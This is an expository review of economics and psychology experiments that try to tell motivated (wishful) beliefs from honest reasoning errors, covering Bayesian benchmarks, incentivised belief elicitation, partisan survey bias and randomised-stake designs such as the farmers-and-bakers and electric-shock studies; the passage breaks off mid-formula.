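# Experimental methods for separating motivated beliefs from honest mistakes

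## What a motivated belief is, and why an error alone does not reveal one

A motivated belief is a belief shifted towards what a person wants to be true, beyond what that person's information supports. Psychologists and economists have studied such beliefs for decades under several names, including self-serving bias, cognitive dissonance, over-optimism and overconfidence (Mayraz, 2011, *Wishful Thinking*). The interest is partly practical, because researchers have linked overconfidence to excessive entry into competitive markets, distorted merger decisions and political polarization. Much of the same behaviour could also be explained by honest mistakes. These are errors that result from limited information or faulty reasoning, and they would be the same whatever the person wanted.

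A man puts his flat up for sale expecting to get 400,000 euros, and it sells for 350,000. He may have overestimated the price because he wanted it to be high. Or he may have looked at what his neighbours were asking instead of what buyers finally paid them, in which case a buyer reading the same advertisements would also have guessed 400,000. The error is the same either way, so it doesn't reveal which explanation is right. That depends on what he would have believed, given the same information, if he had been hoping for a low price, which nobody can observe from one man selling one flat.

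### How far a belief should move

Judging whether a belief goes beyond the information requires a standard for what the information supports. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (the belief held before the news arrives) with a likelihood (how probable the news would be under each possible answer) to give a posterior (the belief afterwards). The *Bayesian benchmark* is this posterior when the reliability of the news is known.

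A textbook chapter, *Base Rates, Priors, and Bayes Rule*, uses the example of a cab in an accident. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, so the prior odds on Blue are 15 to 85. A witness says the cab was Blue, and the court's tests show that the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. The witness is therefore four times as likely to say "Blue" about a Blue cab (80%) as about a Green one (20%). Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio of four gives odds of 60 to 85, or a probability of about 41% that the cab was Blue, so it was probably Green despite the witness's report.

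Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

For the cab, the two terms on the right are about −1.73 and +1.39. The additive form is useful because several well-known errors amount to giving one term the wrong weight.

Conservatism means moving less than the Bayesian benchmark after any news, good or bad. Somebody who gives the witness half the proper weight ends at 26% for Blue. Base-rate neglect means giving the prior too little weight, and somebody who ignores the 15% prior altogether ends at 80%. Confirmation bias means weighting news by whether it fits what the person already believes, so a juror who starts out thinking "Green" gives too little weight to a report of "Blue" and too much to a report of "Green". People can make all three errors without caring what colour the cab was.

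People can also be wrong without noticing it. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) compares people's stated confidence in their updated beliefs with how often those beliefs fell within three percentage points of the Bayesian answer. On average, stated confidence exceeded the hit rate by 73 percentage points in a high-confidence condition and by 51 points in a low-confidence condition. A person's sincere certainty therefore doesn't help determine whether a belief is motivated or an honest mistake.

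An error without a motive can also look like a motivated one. Suppose a student thinks she has a 30% chance of being in the top half on a test, and then gets a hint that is right two times in three. Bayes' rule takes her to 46% after a good hint and 18% after a bad one. If she gives her prior only half its due weight, for reasons unrelated to her wishes, she ends up at 57% and 25% instead. Both figures are too high, so an observer would call her an optimist. If she starts at 70%, Bayes' rule gives 82% and 54%, but the same error takes her to 75% and 43%, and she looks like a pessimist.

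Confirmation bias can also look like motivated reasoning in people who already think well of themselves, since praise fits both what they believe and what they like. Conservatism shrinks every response to news, which may make a motive's effect too small to measure. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, gives this as one reason why experiments with informative news have produced mixed results on whether people learn more from good news than from bad.

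### A famous bias that may contain no error

In many surveys, most people rate themselves better than average at easy things such as driving. Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* that this does not prove that many people are fooling themselves, even though only half of a population can be in its top half.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, illustrate the argument with three kinds of driver, equally common. In a given period a low-skilled driver has an accident with probability 4/5, a medium-skilled driver with probability 2/5, and a high-skilled driver never. At first nobody knows their own skill. Then everybody drives for one period, and 60% of them have no accident (the average of 1/5, 3/5 and 1). Each of these accident-free drivers now applies Bayes' rule:

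| Skill | Prior | Chance of no accident | Posterior after no accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| High | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 |

Every driver who had a good year correctly concludes from it that they have a 56% chance of being in the top third of drivers. So 60% of the population rate themselves above average without anyone making an error, even though many of them are medium or low in skill.

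This argument has limits. In a population of rational people who know the overall spread of skill, the probabilities that individuals give to being in the top 30% must average 30%. If a share x of people each claim a probability of at least q, the average is at least q times x, so q times x cannot exceed 30%. If putting yourself in the top 30% means you think you have at least an even chance of being there, q is one half, and at most 60% of people can rationally do so. In Ola Svenson's 1981 driving survey, 82.5% of the American subjects did. That is too many if they meant "at least an even chance", but Svenson did not ask. Protte (2025) notes in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* that Svenson's Swedish subjects were within the limit.

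Most later experiments designed to respect these limits still found some real overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore used bets for money and found it on easy quizzes. Christoph Merkle and Martin Weber, whose work Protte reviews, asked people for their full range of beliefs about their rank and rejected the rational explanation in four of six domains.

Even real overconfidence is not enough to show a motive. The quiz results may arise because people see they have done well on an easy test and forget that everyone else found it easy too. That reasoning error would make people overrate themselves even if they had no wish to think well of themselves. Lemoine (2025) models people who learn about their ability from the results of their own efforts, and finds that even rational Bayesians misjudge themselves on average, upwards or downwards depending on how predictable those results are.

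### How a wish could get into a belief

In one family of theories, a person with a motivated belief balances the comfort of a rosy belief against the worse decisions it leads to. Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, model this balance for someone judging the probability of having scored in the top half on an IQ test. The comfort is belief utility, the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, and its strength is a. It may be pride in one's ability, or hope and dread about the future. The model weighs this against M, the prize that the person is more likely to win by reporting accurately, and b, the mental strain of distorting what one knows.

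Let d be the gap between the chosen belief and the Bayesian one. Leaving out terms that the person cannot affect, the payoff from a distortion of size d is

a × d − (M/2 + b) × d²

and it is highest when d equals a / (M + 2b). Hence:

chosen belief = Bayesian belief + a / (M + 2b)

If a = 0.1 and b = 0, the distortion d is 0.05 when M is 2, so a person whose evidence supports 50% believes 55%. When M is 20, d falls to 0.005 and the person believes 50.5%. Comfort rises linearly with d, while the loss from distortion rises with d squared, so the loss from a very small distortion is always close to zero. On this theory, anyone with a above zero therefore distorts their belief at least slightly.

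According to Mayraz, the best-known theory of this kind is Optimal Expectations, which Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published in 2005. People in their model enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, and they take that enjoyment into account when choosing their beliefs. Those beliefs then govern later decisions and change only by Bayes' rule. Mayraz and Thaler differ on where to place Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2002 model of self-confidence. Mayraz puts it in the same family as Optimal Expectations, while Thaler considers it closer to his own approach because it works through selective memory.

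The other family drops the trade. Here desire acts like an extra piece of evidence, and it does so whatever the cost. In Thaler's version the sum from Bayes' rule simply gains a term:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + susceptibility × motive

"Motive" here is how much more attractive one answer is than the other, and "susceptibility" is how strongly that attraction affects the person's belief. When susceptibility is zero, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. The added term changes beliefs most when the evidence is inconclusive. If the term is 0.4, someone whose evidence supports 50% believes 60%, while someone whose evidence supports 95% believes about 97%. Mayraz proposed a similar "non-strategic" model, in which desire affects a person's beliefs in general, not only how they interpret new information.

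The new formula does not include the prize M, so the families make different predictions about whether higher stakes reduce bias. If people weigh the comfort of a distorted belief against its drawbacks, a patient facing a serious operation or an investor with a fortune at risk should hold fairly accurate beliefs. On the non-strategic account, they may be as biased as anyone, provided they are uncertain enough. An experimenter can test this by raising the accuracy bonus, a payment that grows with the correctness of a stated belief. But if the strain of self-deception, b in the first formula, is the main drawback, a larger bonus changes beliefs so little that people who make this trade-off are hard to distinguish from people who don't. With a = 5 and b = 49, the distortion again starts at 0.05 when M is 2, but falls only to about 0.042 when M is 20.

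### Two ways to identify a motive

One strategy is to vary the motive and hold the information fixed. The experimenter gives two groups the same facts and the same question, but one group gains if the answer is high and the other if it is low. Both groups may update their beliefs too conservatively, neglect base rates or misread the facts in some way no one has thought of. As Mayraz points out, there is no plausible reason for such errors to differ between the groups, so a gap between their average answers points to the motive. The experimenter doesn't need to know the true answer or the Bayesian one. However, the method cannot identify which individuals' beliefs were affected by the motive, or show whether it affected both groups or only one.

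Holding information fixed is hard. In a series of bargaining experiments in the 1990s, people in the role of plaintiff predicted higher court awards than people in the role of defendant. Wishful thinking would explain the gap, but the roles quite possibly changed what people knew as well as what they wanted. Mayraz notes that both sides were preparing to argue a case, and each may have read the file for its own best points and then remembered those. Studies that compare beliefs about one's own IQ with beliefs about a stranger's raise a similar concern. Drobner and Goerg object that the two questions differ in much besides the motive, including the prior, and the example of the student with the 30% prior shows why a difference in priors matters.

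The alternative is to give people information that should not change their beliefs. When news is equally likely whichever answer is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Conservatism and confirmation bias both put the wrong weight on that logarithm, but any weight times zero is zero, so neither error can explain beliefs that still move towards what people would like. Thaler produces such news by asking for a number that the person thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that either always tells the truth or always lies then says whether the number is too high or too low. The person considers both reports equally likely from either kind of source, so the report gives no reason to trust the source more or less. The weak point is that the report does carry information if the number was not really the person's midpoint.

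The difference between a motivated belief and an honest mistake matters to anyone who infers people's values from their choices or ratings, including developers who train AI systems on human judgments. Suppose a rater marks a false but flattering answer as the better one. If the rater did not know the relevant fact, the rating is evidence of ignorance, and supplying the fact should correct it. If the rater wanted the answer to be true, the rating is some evidence of what the rater wants but a poor guide to what is true, and supplying the fact may not change it.

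## Measuring beliefs with payments for accuracy

Experiments on motivated belief rely on what people say they believe, but people often have reasons to misstate their beliefs, such as wanting to boast. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) describes an experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann in which people judged whether they had beaten the average on a quiz. Those who had to give their answer aloud in front of others rated themselves higher than those who only typed it.

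Some survey respondents answer out of party loyalty. In a national survey in 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had got better since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), who cite these figures in *You Cannot be Serious*, suspected that some of the Democrats knew better or could have worked it out. Other respondents hardly think about the question. In one of the surveys Prior and his co-authors ran, about one respondent in ten put the unemployment rate above 30%.

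Economists try to elicit honest reports of beliefs by paying for accuracy. A good payment rule makes the honest report the most profitable one, but some rules reward exaggeration. For example, if an experimenter pays people in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever turns out to be true, someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance earns the most, on average, by reporting 100%.

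### The binarized scoring rule

Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui popularised in 2013, everyone plays for the same prize, say $8, and the report affects only the chance of winning it. Suppose a woman has taken a test and reports a probability q that she scored in the top half. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If she did score in the top half, she wins when her report is above at least one of the two numbers, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If she did not, she wins when her report is below at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − q².

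If she believes that her chance of being in the top half is 60%, her options look like this:

| Report | Chance of prize if in top half | Chance of prize if not | Overall chance, given a 60% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 76% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 75% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The honest report is best, with a winning probability of 0.76. For any belief p, the overall chance works out as

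1 − p + p² − (q − p)²

and only the last term depends on the report, so she does best by setting q equal to p. The same term shows how weak the incentive is. Reporting 80% instead of 60% lowers her chance of winning by 0.2², or four percentage points, which is worth 32 cents when the prize is $8. Exaggerating by ten points costs her 8 cents.

The older quadratic scoring rule paid people according to their squared error, so those who disliked risk could even out their earnings by reporting something close to 50%. The single fixed prize is meant to prevent this, because anyone who wants the best chance of winning it should report honestly, whatever they feel about risk.

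### Matching probabilities

The other common method is based on a procedure by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak for finding out how much something is worth to a person. Several researchers adapted it to measure beliefs, most recently Karni in 2009. The woman again reports a probability q, and the computer draws a random number x between 0 and 1. If x is above q, she plays a lottery that wins with probability x. Otherwise, she wins the prize if she scored in the top half.

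Her report is therefore the point at which she would swap a bet on herself for a lottery. If she believes 60% but reports 80%, and the computer draws 0.7, she is stuck with a bet that she thinks has a 60% chance when she could have had one with a 70% chance. Her overall chance of winning is

q × p + (1 − q²) / 2

which is 0.68 for an honest report of 60% and 0.66 for a report of 80%. The loss from misreporting is (q − p)² / 2, half as large as under the scoring rule. The lost prize money in Drobner and Goerg's model takes the same form.

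### Where the payments fail

Honest reporting maximises the chance of winning under both methods, but people don't always report honestly. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the scoring rule by telling students the chance that the computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example eight in ten, and then asking them for that same chance. Students who could see how each possible report changed their chances of winning gave the wrong number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who knew only that honesty would maximise their chances. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%.

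Most of the false reports among the informed students lay between the true number and 50%. One student mostly reported 50%, explaining that this gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. The temptation to move a report toward 50% is greatest for people who are nearly certain. Somebody who is 99% sure but reports 89% raises their chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the unlikely urn was used, and lowers it by about one percentage point if the likely urn was used.

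This pull towards the middle is a problem for research on motivated beliefs because it shrinks any difference between two groups' beliefs and makes a person who believes 30% but reports 40% look like an optimist. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Without the numbers on screen, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, but the difference disappeared when the numbers were shown. The practical remedy is to tell people that honesty pays best and give the details only on request. One of the 60 students who got that version of the urn task asked for the details.

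People with a stake in the outcome may also misreport to insure themselves against a bad result. Suppose a man will receive $20 if a share price rises, and he thinks the chance of this is 60%. If he reports 40% instead, his chance of winning the $8 under the scoring rule drops from 76% to 72%, but he becomes more likely to win it when he misses out on the $20. The experimenter would take him for a pessimist. Blanco and colleagues found in 2010 that people do hedge like this in some problems when they are paid for both a choice and a belief. Such hedging pushes reports away from what people hope for, so it could hide wishful thinking in experiments that combine a stake with an accuracy bonus. Paying for only one of the two, picked at random, removes the reason to hedge, because the man can then never collect both.

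When the belief is about oneself, the bias tends to go the other way. The matching method offers a choice between a bet on one's own performance and a bet on a machine, and many people like betting on themselves. In one experiment that Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli review, people bet on their own answer over a stranger's 65% of the time, while their stated beliefs implied that they should do so 56% of the time. In a simple version of the model that Benoît and colleagues propose, a win through one's own performance is worth 1 + c times a win by luck. Someone who believes their chance of success is p is then most satisfied by reporting (1 + c) × p. With c at 0.18, someone who believes 60% reports about 71%.

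To measure this preference, the researchers compared the standard method with a new one in which people chose between two bets on themselves, each on a different task. Under the new method, the average stated chance of being in the top half was 54%, a little above the 50% that an unbiased group would give. Reports under the standard method were 18% higher than people's true beliefs, and the researchers conclude that at least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence was deliberate over-reporting. Taken at face value, this means that much of the overconfidence in earlier experiments was in what people reported, not in what they believed. A second experiment found that people dislike betting that they have done badly, which is also a problem for the scoring rule because it sometimes pays people for performing poorly.

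Paying for accurate beliefs can also change what the beliefs are about. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) give the example of a multiple-choice question followed by a paid question about whether the answer was right. A student might be 40% sure of her best answer and certain that another answer is wrong. If a correct answer pays $2 and the scoring rule has an $8 prize, she earns $6.88 on average by giving her best answer and reporting her belief honestly. She earns $8 if she instead picks the answer she is certain is wrong and reports a 0% chance of being right. Her reported belief is still honest, but her test result no longer measures what she knows.

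The matching method avoids the problem in this case because the chance of winning rises with the probability of being right. But Pęski and Stewart prove that no payment rule works when people take a test with several questions and then state the chance that their score is above a fixed cutoff. Much research on overconfidence uses similar questions, such as the chance of being in the top half. Experimenters can keep the belief question secret until the test is over, but that is unlikely to work when the same people go through several rounds.

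### Paying partisans for correct answers

Despite these problems, even a small payment can change what people say. The clearest cases come from politics, where loyalty gives people a reason to misreport. In 2004 and 2008, Prior and colleagues asked national samples of Americans for figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage looking up answers. Randomly chosen respondents could earn $1 (in 2004) or $2 (in 2008) for each correct answer. The researchers measured partisan bias by subtracting the errors that didn't suit a respondent's own party from those that did. Payment reduced this bias by nearly half, from 11.5 percentage points (39.6% minus 28.1%) to 6.1. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 2.6 points on the 5.4-point reduction.

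A third group in 2008 got no money, only a message in red type saying it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for people who could earn $2 per answer and 9.9 for those who got neither the money nor the message. If a request reduces bias about as much as $2 per answer, many respondents can't have been very attached to their partisan answers.

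John Bullock and colleagues published a similar study the same year. When they also paid people for admitting they didn't know, the gap between the parties shrank further, which suggests some of the remaining partisan answers were guesses. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later paid people for correct answers on topics such as climate change and voter fraud.

Two newer studies used questions whose answers people were unlikely to know. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, reversed half of them, and asked liberals and conservatives which were true. *When Talk Isn’t Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) asked Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election to forecast inflation, and offered up to $10, paid a year later, for an accurate forecast.

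| Experiment | Subject | Share of partisan gap removed by payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues | Economic statistics | 47% |
| Bullock and colleagues | Political facts | Slightly more than half |
| Peterson and Iyengar | Politicised facts | About a third |
| Stein and colleagues, 10 cents per answer | Unfamiliar research findings | 33.5% |
| Stein and colleagues, $1.50 per answer | Unfamiliar research findings | 21.6% |
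| Rholes and Wabitsch | Next year's inflation | About 70% |

The studies measure the gap in different ways, so their percentages are only loosely comparable. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports that Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies, some of which used appeals and other methods instead of money, and attributed about a quarter of the measured partisan bias to exaggeration. Payment alone reduced the bias by about a third.

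Among people with no accuracy bonus, Democrats' average inflation forecast rose from 1.72% before the election to 11.62% after Donald Trump took office, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. It is hard to believe that the average Republican really expected prices to fall. But Graham also studied how Democrats and Republicans swapped their ratings of the economy after the same election, and he attributed the swap to differences in judgment, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. The two findings may be compatible, since a general rating of the economy leaves more room for judgment than a forecast that somebody will check against official statistics.

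### Reading the gap that goes and the gap that stays

People who change their answers for money need not have held a motivated belief. Some presumably knew the truth but preferred to give the answer that favored their party. Others had not made much effort. Prior and colleagues imagine a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because a Republican is president. With $2 at stake, she may think of a better basis for her answer.

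However, the payment may also have changed what some people believed. People who want a pleasant answer can stop searching their memory once they find one, but a bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to keep searching. If people weigh the comfort of a belief against the losses from being wrong, as in Optimal Expectations, a bonus should make their beliefs more accurate. In that case, the bonus removes a real motivated belief, and the researcher wrongly concludes that people were insincere when they gave the unpaid answer.

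One result from Peterson and Iyengar counts somewhat against this. Their participants chose one of five articles to read before answering, and the options included articles from the left, the right and a specialist source. Payment did not change which source they chose, according to PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020). If payment made people try harder to be right, they might have chosen the specialist source more often, though they could also have read the same article more fairly.

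The gap that remains after payment is harder to interpret. A little of it may still come from insincere answers, if some people value a loyal answer more than the bonus. But when Stein and colleagues made the bonus fifteen times larger, the gap shrank no further, although they recruited the two groups from different websites. In the high-stakes version, participants lost an average of 57% of their possible bonus. The researchers also tried a version in which calling a false message true cost $1.50, calling a true one true earned only 50 cents, and calling any message false cost nothing. Most of the gap remained, so these people seem to have believed what they said.

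People who still give a wrong answer when paid for accuracy may believe it because they want to. On Mayraz's and Thaler's accounts, desire shifts beliefs whatever the stakes, so a bonus would leave the shift in place. But they may equally be making an honest mistake. A bonus gives them a reason to report what they know, but no new information. For example, a Democrat and a Republican who read different newspapers can both apply Bayes' rule correctly, disagree, and willingly bet money on their answers.

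Rholes and Wabitsch tried to deal with this by showing everyone the same inflation projections from the US central bank and asking again. Supporters of the two parties seemed to learn different amounts from the projections when they weren't paid for accuracy, but this difference largely vanished when they were. Studies that infer motivated updating from unpaid answers may therefore be misleading. The remaining disagreement was concentrated among people who were pessimistic about the economy and whose party was out of power, and Rholes and Wabitsch interpreted it as motivated belief. But these people had chosen their party, their newspapers and many of their friends long before the survey, and any of these could have made them pessimistic. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to sides.

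## Assigning at random which outcome a person benefits from

If researchers randomly assign which of two outcomes each person benefits from and show everyone the same evidence, a gap between the two groups' average beliefs must come from what they stand to gain, as long as the groups are large enough for chance differences between them to average out.

Stakes that people choose for themselves are harder to interpret than stakes assigned at random. Knox and Inkster found in 1968 that placing a bet on a horse made people more confident that it would win. Their confidence could reflect wishful thinking, which means judging an outcome more likely because one would benefit from it. But Mayraz points out that because the bettors had picked the horse themselves, its performance would also reflect on their judgment. If a coin toss had assigned the horse, only their winnings would have been at stake.

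### Plaintiffs and defendants

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues had pairs of participants read about a motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and the two tried to agree on a settlement. Both knew they had the same file. In this series of experiments, plaintiffs still expected the judge to award more than defendants did, and pairs with a larger bias were more likely to fail to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely the same results.

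Although everyone received the same file, Babcock and her colleagues found signs that people read it selectively. Some participants learned their role before reading the file and others only afterwards, and those who knew it while reading deadlocked more often. Everyone had a stake by the time they bargained, so the stake alone can't explain the difference. In a later review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the information.

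Whether this counts as motivated belief depends on why people read selectively. Someone who skips a page because it is unwelcome ends up with a motivated belief, but someone who skips it because their job is to collect arguments for one side, and who then forgets having collected only half of them, has made an honest mistake. The experiments can't separate these two reasons because the role gave people both a preferred outcome and the job of arguing for it.

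### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz designed an experiment that involved no arguing. In 12 laboratory sessions at Oxford, 145 students looked at charts of wheat prices and predicted the price on day 100. In half of the sessions, the students played farmers who had spent £4,000 growing wheat and would sell it at the day 100 price. In the other half, they played bakers who would sell their bread for £16,000 and had to buy wheat at the day 100 price. The price was always between £4,000 and £16,000, so both roles could make a notional profit of up to £12,000. In most sessions, students received £1 in real money for each £1,000 of this profit. They also earned a bonus for accuracy. Each student made predictions for 12 charts and was paid for one chosen at random.

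A chart with a single price line leaves much less room for selective reading than a legal file, although a farmer could still focus on the periods when the price rose.

On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, with a standard error of £123. The gap is about 4% of the possible range, and a price difference of that size was worth 45 pence to the student. This estimate excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had sometimes reported something other than their best guess. Including them reduces the gap to £390, as one would expect if some of them were hedging against a bad price. The gap was £635 on the six charts the students were least confident about and £269 on the other six.

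One weakness is that everyone in a session had the same role, and there were only six sessions per role. Anything unusual about a session, such as a question asked aloud, could affect everyone in it. Mayraz's standard errors allow for similarities between one student's predictions but not within a session.

### A replication with the opposite result

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, tried a similar design on 181 people recruited online and found the reverse. On average, bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did. A third group, who had no role, predicted prices $238 above the farmers' and $189 below the bakers'. Both farmers and bakers therefore seemed to expect the outcome that was worse for them.

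Some differences between the experiments might matter. Mayraz's bonus shrank gradually as predictions got worse, while Huseynov and colleagues paid $10 for a prediction within $50 of the true price. On a scale from $500 to $16,000, many participants may have felt they had little chance of getting that close. Huseynov and colleagues mention an $8 participation payment and the $10 prize, but not whether participants received any of their profits from the wheat. If they didn't, they had little reason to hope for a particular price.

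The main regression is also flawed. It includes a separate term for each participant, but each participant had only one role, so it can't separate the effect of being a farmer from the personalities of the people assigned to be farmers. The standard errors for the two roles come out as zero. A simple comparison of averages did show a significant difference between farmers and bakers. Still, the experiment is better evidence that Mayraz's result is fragile than that people are generally pessimistic.

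Mayraz's theory can describe both results. In *Priors and Desires*, which sets out the theory, the number for a person's susceptibility to desire can be negative, which makes that person a pessimist. But the theory doesn't explain why Oxford students should be optimists and an online sample pessimists.

Huseynov and colleagues had more success with cattle producers, who took the role of buyer or seller, watched videos of bulls and predicted their sale prices. The producers were optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they also saw standard measures of each bull's breeding value. Ingram's *Predicting seedstock bull prices* (2023) reports the same finding for producers in Alabama and Tennessee, probably from the same experiment. The finding fits Mayraz's result that the gap was smaller on charts with less uncertainty.

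### Electric shocks and lost money

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In four of them, everyone faced the same kinds of stake, but the researchers changed which answer was unwelcome during the experiment. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory wore an electrode on one wrist. A striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some blocks of trials, a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, and a right tilt meant no shock. In other blocks, this was reversed. The participants' answers had no effect on the shocks.

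People who dread the shock have a reason to see the harmless tilt. If this sways their answers, they will be right more often when the pattern is harmless than when it is threatening, and the gap measures their wishful thinking. Participants were right about 72.3% of the harmless patterns and 68.6% of the threatening ones. Each tilt was the threatening one in turn, so a habit of answering "left" would cancel out.

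The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Experiment | People | Task | Possible harm | Accuracy bonus | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Shock | €1 or €20 | 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4 points |
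| 4 | 407 | More red or more blue among 100 dots | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8 points |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | £1 | 14 points |

In each of the first four experiments, wishful thinking was stronger when the pattern was harder to identify. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 points for the others.

Each person answered dozens of questions, so this design can also measure wishful thinking in individuals, which a comparison between farmers and bakers cannot. People's wishful thinking in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half. Most people leaned towards the pleasant answer, but some leaned towards the unpleasant one.

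Some participants may have felt that choosing the threatening answer would bring on the harm. This illusion of control is a problem for a 2006 experiment by Balcetis and Dunning. They showed people a figure that could be either a B or a 13 and told them that one of the two would get them a drink or food they preferred, so participants could reasonably think that their answer decided what they got. Engelmann and colleagues asked the people in experiments 2 to 4 what had determined their losses, and 81% correctly chose the pattern. The average gap was 8.3 points for those who answered correctly and 9.7 points for those who answered wrongly, and the difference was not significant.

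The accuracy gap between harmless and threatening patterns was largest for hard patterns. This is evidence against the explanation that people recognised threatening patterns but pressed the wrong key out of fear. Fear should have produced the largest gap for easy patterns, which people are surest to recognise. When there was no threat, accuracy lay between the rates for harmless and threatening patterns. This also fits wishful thinking, which should raise accuracy for harmless patterns and lower it for threatening ones.

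### Beliefs or guesses

Mayraz found no support for the idea that students were just picking numbers they liked. Farmers who thought wheat prices were impossible to predict could have written down a high number without believing it. Mayraz reasoned that this would produce the largest gap among students with the least confidence in their predictions. The gap was £628 among the more confident half and £276 among the less confident half, and it was also larger among students who thought that financial prices were predictable. These differences could be due to chance (the p-values are 0.07 and 0.10).

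The same objection is more serious for Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, where there were only two possible answers. If a participant had no idea on 8% of trials, always picked the harmless pattern on those, and answered the rest without bias, accuracy would be eight points higher for harmless patterns than for threatening ones, about the average gap in the first four experiments. These guesses would be more common when patterns were hard to identify. A larger bonus would not discourage them, because either answer would be equally likely to earn it.

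The shock experiment provides some evidence against this explanation, because participants also stated how confident they were and could earn money for accuracy. Someone who is purely guessing should report 50% confidence whichever answer they give, so their stated probabilities should show no bias. But the bias in stated probabilities was about as large as the bias in answers. On average, participants gave the threatening pattern a probability of 48.6%, when it had appeared half the time. The online experiments did not measure confidence, so guesses may account for some of the larger gaps there.

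According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but found no wishful thinking in their stated confidence or probabilities. Someone who predicts that their team will win may still put the chance at 50%. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* similarly describes the evidence that people overestimate the likelihood of desirable events as weak and controversial, but the evidence that they bet more heavily on those events as strong. Other people then mistake these bets for a sign of good information, so trading in a laboratory market can spread optimism.

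Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed instead that having a stake in an event makes people aroused, and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. They would therefore overestimate the chance of bad outcomes as well as good ones. De Molière and Harris (2016) could not replicate the earlier results, and their meta-analysis favoured the conclusion of no effect. Engelmann and colleagues' main finding also goes against this explanation, since the threat of a shock made people less likely to report the threatening pattern.

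### The cost of being wrong

So far, the stake has been what a person gains or loses from the outcome. People also have a stake in being right, which experimenters can change separately through the accuracy bonus. The two families of theory disagree about what should happen when they do. Mayraz derived a formula for the gap between farmers and bakers from each. For Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), in which people balance the pleasure of optimism against the cost of bad decisions, it is

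gap = 2 × [η / (1 − η)] × κσ² / α

and for his own theory it is

gap = 2 × ψ × κσ²

Here κ is how much a student's earnings depend on the wheat price, σ² is how uncertain the student is, α is the size of the accuracy bonus, η is the weight the student puts on enjoying the prospect of a profit, and ψ is the student's susceptibility to desire. Both formulas predict more bias when people are more uncertain. But only the first includes the bonus, and it predicts that a bonus five times as large will cut the gap to a fifth.

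The gap was £298 in Mayraz's sessions with a maximum bonus of £1, £569 in those with a maximum of £2 and £645 in those with a maximum of £5. The increase could easily be due to chance, but the data reject the predicted decrease (p = 0.014).

This doesn't refute every theory in which people weigh comfort against accuracy. If the main drawback of self-deception is mental strain, which Optimal Expectations leaves out, a larger bonus should have little effect. Engelmann and colleagues took account of this in two ways. They used much larger changes in the bonus, up to 200-fold, and they started from a model that includes the strain:

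wishful thinking = 2 × s × q × Z / (M + 2λ)

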